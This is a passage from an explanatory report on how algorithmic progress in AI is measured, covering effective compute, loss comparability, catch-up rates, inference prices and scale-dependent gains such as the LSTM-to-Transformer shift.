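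Karpathy's figure for the falling cost of training is easy to confuse with this one. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73. Karpathy measured that level by an average over 22 benchmark evaluations, not by loss, and compared prices on 2019 chips with prices on H100s. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024, which would leave a reduction of about 60-fold from all other causes.

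### Where loss stops being comparable

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models predict the same text equally well, but one uses tokens that average four bytes and the other uses tokens that average five, a loss of 3.28 for the first corresponds to a loss of 4.10 for the second. Dividing each loss by the average token length removes this difference, which is why the contest in *Record submissions* scores entries in bits per byte. A tokenizer can also speed up training. In January 2025 a contestant finished the speedrun in 2.77 minutes with a tokenizer that needed a vocabulary only about half the size. Jordan ruled the run outside the contest, because the rules fix the tokens, but listed it as a notable attempt.

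Loss also depends on the training and test text. The floor E depends partly on the test text, since formulaic writing is easier to predict than varied writing, and a model has an advantage if its training text resembles the test text. The speedrun avoids these problems by holding the data fixed, but this excludes gains from better data, which could be large. Using Karpathy's reproductions, Gundlach estimates that counting better data, and better ways of using it, would raise the total gain since GPT-2 from roughly 30-fold to 300-fold. The extra factor of ten is based on scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of completing sentences, and on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained the original model.

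Records set on a small model may also fail to carry over to large ones. The speedrun's main track trains a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than frontier models have. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. In a test he reports, the October 2024 code, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233 instead of $576. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the small model's record had by then fallen by a factor of more than three. At least one invention from the contest, Muon, has since been used in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

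The most serious limit for current systems is that loss captures little of the gain from post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Much of that work is now reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for answers that succeed. A model can become far better at solving problems this way without predicting web pages any better. Epoch AI thinks all the estimates of software progress it reviewed capture post-training gains poorly. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders can't convert its gains into compute as they can with loss. If laboratories move researchers from pretraining to post-training, a production-function model that counts all of them as research input but measures output by loss will show falling returns, however productive the new work is.

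## Compute saved at a fixed level of performance

The performance an analyst holds fixed can be a loss, but it can also be an exam score, which reflects post-training as well. The compute-equivalent gain of a newer method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach that performance. If a result that once took 100 units of training compute now takes 25, the gain is 4. Modellers of AI research usually build their output variable from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by all such gains since some base year. However, published estimates of how fast software improves effective compute range from less than twofold to almost sixtyfold a year.

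### Why effective compute became the usual choice

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) defined the effective compute of 2018 models as the compute engineers would have needed to match those models' results by scaling up the methods of 2012, with bigger models, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. They estimated that physical compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years and that better algorithms had made each operation 25 times as effective, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

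Compute savings are measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. This unit is the same for every task. Points on a test are harder to compare. Hernandez and Brown note that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points.

Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so their logarithms add. The 7.5 million-fold increase is 22.8 doublings, of which 18.2 came from physical compute and 4.6 from algorithms. To estimate what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, a forecaster can count only the 4.6 doublings from algorithms. This works only if an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in large runs as in small ones, an assumption that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

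Only 4.6 of the 22.8 doublings came from research on algorithms. A modeller who entered all 22.8 as the growth of A, with that research as the input, would get an r about five times too high, because most of the growth came from more and better chips. So when this kind of model uses effective compute as A, physical compute has to stay fixed, so that A changes only through the accumulated compute-equivalent gain.

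Effective compute also fixes which power of A to use, a choice the Jones law leaves open. By convention, one doubling of A is equivalent to one doubling of training compute, so estimates of r from different studies are at least on the same scale.

Nobody trained a 2012 model with 2018 quantities of compute, so researchers have to infer A from what did happen. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual procedure to how economists measure total factor productivity. A is the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain, so it includes any error in measuring compute or its effects.

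### Reaching an old result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown avoided the need for the unobserved 2012 runs by measuring how much compute newer methods needed to match an old result. They used the result of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the wave of interest in the technology in 2012. When AlexNet classified photographs from the ImageNet collection, the correct label was among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

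Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of networks newer than AlexNet, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's performance. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and each pass took half as many operations. A 44-fold gain over seven years is a doubling about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year.

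The figure is sensitive to details of the training runs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell during training, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The size of the gain also depends on whether it is measured in operations or dollars. For a more demanding target on the same photographs, the operations needed fell 10-fold. Entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the dollar cost of reaching that target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly through newer chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware.

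The main bias comes from the choice of performance threshold. Algorithms seem to have contributed little when the threshold is low enough for an early method to reach with modest extra compute, but nearly everything when it is too high for that method to reach at any realistic scale. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten.

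The method also leaves out the advances that first made a capability possible. The count starts with AlexNet, so the 44-fold figure excludes AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown thought such advances might contribute another 100-fold gain or more, so they regarded their figure as an underestimate.

### A regression over many language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, replaced the single threshold with a statistical model of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. All had results on standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The study starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on a model's number of parameters N and the amount of training text D, and lets both become more effective over time:

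L = E + P · N_eff^(−u) + Q · D_eff^(−v)

N_eff = N · e^(n·t) and D_eff = D · e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and P, Q, u and v are constants. In the preferred version E is zero, because it could not be estimated precisely from the data. The rates n and d describe how fast better software increases the effective contribution of each parameter and each piece of text. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so better software raises effective compute at a rate of n + d. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

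Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried around 90 versions of the model, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

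Their results, extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, imply that better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They caution that no two models in the data show an algorithmic gain even half that large, and that the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, made this warning more specific. The regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date, but laboratories differ, and they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

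Suppose two laboratories train models in the same year and reach the same loss, one with good algorithms and a small dataset, the other with poor algorithms and ten times as much text. An analyst who can't see the algorithms will conclude that ten times more text has almost no effect on loss. When losses then fall from year to year, the analyst will attribute little of the fall to growing datasets and most of it to software progress. The analyst will also overestimate how much more text it would take to achieve the same fall without better algorithms. Both errors make the estimated rate of software progress too high.

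Whitfill's evidence for this is the exponent v, which is around 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly fall in log loss divided by v, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. For example, a rate of 0.9 means that data efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the corrected rate of 0.1 means it grows about 10% a year. Correcting the exponent would also reduce the shortcut estimate of r ninefold.

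Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way, if the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms. Simulations used the study's real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of 45% a year. The regression returned 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets (correlation −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with larger ones (correlation 0.5). In Epoch AI's newsletter, a co-author of the 2024 study calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newsletter also reports a wider interval for the study, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

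One remedy is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* did this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and Epoch AI lists the resulting rate of progress as 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. This keeps differences between laboratories from distorting the estimated effect of compute, but an estimate based on two families is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency from the Epoch Capabilities Index, reports 3.5-fold a year when it estimates the effect of compute across all models instead of within families, and warns that this choice lowers the result.

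### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

Both studies are now dated, because their data end in 2019 and 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls after one developer first reaches that capability.

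It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. It applies the following procedure at each of a series of score thresholds.

1. List the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any model before them.
2. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.
3. Fit a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required.

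For the median threshold, the fall was 16-fold per year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights the author chose by judgement, gave a 57-fold fall per year, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

The individual slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, the fall is 8.6-fold a year, based on eight record-setting models. It is 210-fold a year at 25 (seven models), 30,000-fold at 45 (six models) and 2.1-fold at 50 (only two models).

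Part of this spread arises because some models that reached a performance level first used unusually large amounts of compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and it used a vast amount. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a week is too short for research progress to explain the difference. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

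Such cases affect the average more than the median. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the results because their developers had used more compute to make up for poor efficiency. The author removed both models, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the figure was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. Even so, the critic forecast about 13-fold progress for the year to September 2026, close to the author's forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

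The method is also biased upward, because it selects the lowest compute estimate at every step. If Epoch AI's figure for one model is ten times too low, that model sets a false record, whereas a figure ten times too high usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis found progress of about 200-fold a year because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong.

### Why catch-up can outrun the frontier

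Effective compute was meant to measure progress at the frontier, which is how far software improvements raise the best performance anyone can get from a given amount of compute. Catch-up is a different quantity and can be much faster, because later developers can learn from existing models.

The clearest example is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that used 3% of the larger model's training compute and kept 97% of its performance. Developers can also have a strong model write or filter the training text for a weaker one. Estimates of training compute normally cover only the new model, so they leave out the compute used to build the stronger one.

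Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model that scores 60 on some index. It then trains a small model on the large one's answers, and the small one also scores about 60 after 3 × 10²³ operations. A catch-up study will record a 33-fold gain. But the laboratory needed the large model first, so its total compute has risen slightly, and the best score it can reach with 10²⁵ operations is still 60. If efficiency at the frontier had risen 33-fold, a new run of 10²⁵ operations would perform as well as a run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations using the old methods, and no one in this example has attempted a run that large.

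Now suppose that nobody invents anything else, but each year the laboratory buys more chips, trains a bigger model and distils it six months later. At every new threshold, the compute required falls 33-fold within half a year, and a line fitted to that fall gives a rate of more than 1,000-fold a year. The measured rate would stay that high as long as the laboratory kept buying chips, even with no algorithmic progress at the frontier. In a model of research with hardware fixed, using this catch-up rate as the growth rate of A would be badly misleading.

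In practice, catch-up also includes real improvements in method, and some of what developers learn from an existing model may also help at the frontier. For instance, the newsletter's author thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

Whether to count distilled models depends on the question. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them, as far as public information allows. MIRI includes them because it wants to know how soon other groups will be able to train a model with a given capability, and those groups will use whatever existing models they can get. Including them is sensible for studying how dangerous capabilities spread.

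### Inference efficiency and the price of an answer

These estimates all concern training efficiency, except for the dollar costs in DawnBench. Inference efficiency, the performance per unit of compute used to run a finished model, may improve at a different rate. In image classification, the two improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months, while the compute needed for training halved about every 16 months.

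This link no longer holds for language models that reason at length. MIRI compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B took about one-eleventh as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. But it cost about 11 times as much to run through the same set of tests, roughly $38 against $3.40, because it wrote 60 million tokens instead of 8.5 million. In this case, the newer model needed less training compute partly because it used more compute on each answer.

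Companies rarely disclose how much compute an answer takes, so researchers use prices instead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. The calculation for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, is as follows.

1. Multiply the tokens that each model used on the benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time.
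2. Discard every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.
3. Fit the logarithm of the remaining prices to score and date. At a fixed score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year.
4. Repeat this for open-weight models only. Anyone with the hardware can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their price fell 4.6-fold a year.
5. Remove the 30% yearly fall in the cost of hardware. This leaves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

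The estimate depends heavily on discarding the beaten models. With all open-weight models included, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware costs did. The residual is therefore 0.85, which taken literally means that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues think this reflects developers pursuing other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but the filter removes the newer models that offered no improvement, so the 3.2 figure describes the best available deals rather than the average model.

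The rate also depends on the level of performance. Among all models, open and closed, the price of achieving a score in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This resembles the threshold problem in image classification. A single growth rate for A averages over these levels, so it shifts if a benchmark contains more hard questions.

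Most of the much higher figures in circulation refer to the price of a token. MIRI estimates that the price per token at a given capability falls 82-fold a year, as a weighted average, and quotes Epoch AI estimates of 9-, 40- and 900-fold for three levels of capability. These figures do not account for models that write many more tokens per answer, as Qwen3 did, and they include the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

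The best performance is getting more expensive, even as older levels of performance get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held the price of running GPQA Diamond fixed, the trend in scores among the best-value models was only about half as steep. A modeller who measures software progress by record scores therefore includes some gains that came from users running more computation.

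### The range of current estimates

Converting the estimates to doublings per year makes them comparable. If research input doubled every year, the last column would also be the shortcut estimate of r.

| Estimate | Data | Quantity that falls | Fold per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training compute, image classification | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute, language-model loss | 2.7 | 1.4 |
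| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Training compute, catch-up | 16 | 4.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Training compute, catch-up | 57 | 5.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Cost of running open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.7 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that imply similar halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI's figure for training compute, 6 months from a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from the estimate in *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI's figure describes training for lower loss up to 2023, while the estimate in *The Price of Progress* describes the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025, so neither is evidence for the other.

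Epoch AI's newsletter gives a broader judgement, meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. The author's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he says his guess might change from day to day. Post-training accounts for much of the uncertainty, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. One comparison in the newsletter suggests a slower improvement of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

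A 10-fold gain each year would also make the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe. The newsletter questions whether changes in architecture and training algorithms can account for this. Gundlach's estimate of the gain since GPT-2 gives this doubt some support, because it is thousands of times smaller even when it includes better data. The newsletter suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including text written by other models, and from methods that save more compute at larger scales.

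The most recent model in this literature, by Tadepalli, includes a growth rate for efficiency, which he defines as the research that AI systems can do per unit of compute spent on running them. He takes the baseline rate from published work that includes the study by Ho and colleagues, so he is partly using an estimate for training to set a rate for inference. The rate has a large effect on his forecast. In his simulations, AI progress accelerated without limit in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

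## When the measured gain depends on scale and on the baseline

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, tests experimentally whether new methods save the same proportion of compute in large runs as in small ones. Most of the methods it covers do, but the savings from the two most important ones vary with scale. A single compute-equivalent gain can't describe those two, so the paper replaces it with a function that gives the gain for each amount of training compute.

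### Small gains in small models

The MIT team began with ablations, experiments that remove or downgrade one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They used a small model with only 3.6 million parameters, built as a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

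| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the model's weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

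Multiplying such gains together overstates their joint effect. For four changes made since the original Transformer of 2017, multiplying the separate gains gives a 3.55-fold saving, but when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured a factor of only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the gains from all the changes between the two gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern model depend on one another, so putting an older part into it does more damage than that part did in its original setting.

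The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many runs. Individual training curves give 2.7 for the same four changes, which is much closer to the prediction.

The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a later experiment with a similar result. It trained models using published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44, but the joint gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. A modeller who built A by multiplying the gains reported for each innovation would therefore make A grow too fast.

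### Two lines with different slopes

A 7.9-fold gain is much smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' regression. To test whether gains grow with model size, the MIT team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team trained both designs on the same web text with the same tokenizer and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

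On a log-log plot of reducible loss against training compute, each design's best results lie near a downward-sloping straight line. If the lines are parallel, the horizontal gap between them, which measures the compute saved, is constant, so one number describes the gain. If the better design has the steeper line, the gap widens as compute grows.

The team found different slopes. With the floor set at 1.9, reducible loss was 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. The gain follows in three steps:

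1. A Transformer trained with C operations reaches a reducible loss of 86.2 · C^(−0.093).
2. An LSTM trained with C_L operations matches it when 39.7 · C_L^(−0.067) equals that loss.
3. Solving for C_L shows that it is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain, C_L/C, is therefore proportional to C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. On these rounded figures, the gain is about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations, 15 at 10¹⁶ and 37 at 10¹⁷.

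A Transformer with the four newer components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and the team treats those four changes as independent of scale. That seems a fair reading of the small runs. But if the exponents are exact, even this small difference would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude, so small runs can't establish that a gain stays constant up to the frontier.

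The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 scaling law from OpenAI, usually called Kaplan scaling after its lead author, recommended putting most additional compute into model size. The 2022 Chinchilla law recommended increasing size and text about equally. The MIT team calculated the gain from this change instead of running experiments. They assumed Chinchilla's equation was true and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. In their formula, the gain grows with the size of the training run, from only about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations to 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

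### Extrapolating to the frontier

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extend these results to the training budgets of 2023 and reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 1,260, or 88% of the total gain in logarithms. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of 1.33 from the newer components and 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The factor of 2 is an estimate from other studies. The reconstructed total falls short of the 22,000-fold figure by a factor of about 6.5, which might reflect better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations that the team did not test.

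The total is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. Epoch AI's newsletter objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the extrapolation runs to about 10²³. The total is also sensitive to the slopes. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across this range.

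It is harder to judge whether the LSTMs were tested fairly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, and the team concedes that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change the slopes. They kept the LSTM at one layer throughout because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but that result is weak evidence about the best design for a model thousands of times larger. Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. The paper cites a study of speech models in which Transformers had the steeper slope, and a study of several architectures, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, that found little difference in how they scaled with data.

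Newer work supports the idea that design can change the slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports architectural changes whose savings increase with scale, contrary to the common belief that architecture affects only the constant. The savings from mixture-of-experts models may also increase with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that estimates their gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and another that estimates it at 20-fold for 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

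Other gains may shrink as models grow. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps small models but eventually harms large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, the 12-fold gain from data in the retraining experiment would overstate the gain from better data at the frontier.

### One series of models, two growth rates

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method an analyst measures the gain against. The paper's example is a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers. Each model uses more compute than the last, and nothing else about the method changes.

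The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the lines widens as runs get larger. Relative to a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, the gain stays at 2, so the growth rate is zero. The table starts the LSTM comparison at an arbitrary gain of 1,000 and assumes compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate the paper uses for frontier models.

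| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |

The 63% is sensitive to the fit, since the rounded exponents above would give about 75%. The zero growth against the dense Transformer depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save a constant factor of 2. If their gain grows with compute, as the studies Forethought cites suggest, the series would show some growth against that baseline too. That rate would still differ from the one measured against the LSTM, even though nobody would have invented anything in either case.

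Both columns are correct, but the first measures how much compute the world would have needed if it had never moved beyond the LSTM, while the second measures how much the method improves on one that laboratories already had. The second is usually more relevant to a model of research output, because this year's researchers did not invent the Transformer. A modeller could update the reference every year, comparing each year's methods with the previous year's at the same compute, and multiply the results. This would remove the spurious growth in the example, but the modeller would still have to choose how much compute to use for the comparison.

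### What happens when compute stops growing

Suppose that the measured gain is the product of two parts: a factor Q, which rises only when researchers find better methods, and C^s, where s describes the steeper slope of methods already in use. Growth in measured output is then

g_A = g_Q + s · g_C

If training compute stops growing, the second term disappears, even if researchers keep finding improvements at the same pace. In the example, the second term alone contributes growth of 63% a year, or 0.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues estimated about 1.4 doublings a year in total. If all 0.7 doublings applied to their period, half of what they measured would come from larger training runs rather than new research.

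Forethought makes a similar calculation from the paper's first version, which had higher totals than the current one. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did at the frontier, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The 13-month figure is an average, and most of the gain behind it came from one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

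This creates a difficulty for production-function models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so a 1% rise in either has the same effect. They therefore infer the effect of better algorithms from the observed effect of compute. They acknowledge that scale-dependent gains break this symmetry. The efficiency of a method with steeper scaling rises with compute, so the two are no longer separate inputs. They summarise the MIT results as efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, and list the dependence on training compute among the best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

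The difficulty is smaller for forecasts in which compute keeps growing. In the model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a shift in the exponent has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate of investment by a constant. In the LSTM comparison, the logarithm of effective compute grows 1.39 times as fast as that of physical compute. As long as physical compute follows its trend, a forecaster can correctly extrapolate total effective compute without knowing how much of its growth came from research.

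There is a strong case that this progress is more than the effect of added compute. Frontier laboratories train at large scale, where the savings are real, and a laboratory that had kept the LSTM would have to buy more chips to get the same results. The gain required both the Transformer and more chips, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between research and compute. If compute were frozen, laboratories would keep the gains they already have, but the advantage of existing methods over older ones would stop growing.

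New discoveries would still benefit from the scale already reached. If researchers found a method with a steeper slope at 10²⁶ operations, they would immediately get the gain for that scale, which could be far larger than the gain from the same idea at 10¹⁶. For this reason, Forethought argues that scale dependence could move an estimate of progress at fixed compute in either direction. The historical record, corrected for growing compute, suggests slower progress. But that record comes mostly from smaller scales, and a stock of methods that would not have helped anyone before may become useful at larger ones. Past research may also be a poor guide because laboratories expected compute to grow and so had good reason to look for methods that would use it well. They would presumably look for other kinds of methods if compute were frozen.

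How much weight to give that possibility is a matter of judgement. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks it is probably quite hard to find methods that bring large gains without more training compute, partly because researchers would otherwise have found them already. He considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out. He also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data might explain but scale dependence can't.

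A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can still make its largest training run bigger by giving up experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, so a laboratory in that position could make its largest run up to ten times bigger. On the LSTM comparison, a tenfold increase would raise measured efficiency by another factor of 2.4, but the laboratory could make this shift only once.

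### A new paradigm in old units

The Transformer's steeper slope is a mild case of a more general problem. Suppose researchers discover a way of building AI in which each doubling of compute raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. They then make the new methods ten times more efficient. Measured within the new paradigm, this is a gain of 3.3 doublings of effective compute, or a few years of ordinary progress. In today's effective compute, each of those doublings counts as a factor of 1,000, so the same gain is a factor of about ten billion.

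Effective compute is the amount of compute a reference method would need to reach the same capability, but the definition doesn't specify the reference method. A large rise in capability therefore doesn't, by definition, mean an enormous rise in effective compute. Someone who forecasts "ten orders of magnitude of effective compute" and someone who forecasts a tenfold gain in efficiency could be describing the same events using different reference methods.

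One measure is roughly the tenth power of the other, so r would be about ten times as large in the old units. For the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the exponent is only 1.39, so a tenfold improvement in Transformer methods counts as about 24-fold in LSTM units.

If the old method's performance levels off below what the new one achieves, no amount of compute would close the gap and the gain is infinite. The MIT paper notes that its function is undefined in such cases. This limits the use of effective compute to compare methods across a change of paradigm, and is one reason to be wary of forecasts that count many orders of magnitude from an old base year.

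### What larger experiments could settle

The most direct test of the MIT result is to train larger LSTMs, though they need not match a frontier Transformer, which would be far too expensive. If the fitted lines hold, an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ operations should reach a loss of about 3.71. If the lines instead run parallel beyond 10¹⁷ operations, it should reach about 3.42. That difference is easy to measure, and 10²⁰ operations is little compute by current standards. Critics could still object that the LSTM could have been tuned better, but a loss near 3.42 would seriously weaken the extrapolation.

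*pretraining progress is mostly data* proposes repeating the retraining of old recipes and datasets at larger scales, which would show which gains grow and which shrink. The essay argues that its own runs probably miss gains from features that matter mainly in bigger models or with longer texts, and that much model research served to make large runs possible at all, for example by keeping them stable. Such an innovation may save nothing in a small run that would have succeeded without it.

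Some developers already collect this kind of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change to pretraining on a ladder of model sizes. The developers calculate the compute-equivalent gain at each size, examine the trend, and accept a change only if it helps reliably without harming stability or later test scores. They also shrink the data for the smaller runs so that these repeat text as often as the final run will. Records like these, from several laboratories and years, would let a modeller separate Q from C^s instead of guessing.

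There is less evidence for finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that progress shifts the line relating capability to log compute without changing its slope. Checking this would require measuring how much capability rose at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves for future work. Reinforcement learning may be the most important case and the hardest to test. Forethought thinks the gains from it probably grow with scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before developers can reward its successes, and because small models stop improving early. But no one has published a gain function for reinforcement learning, and an experiment would have to separate its effects from those of the pretraining and data selection that come first.

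## Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons

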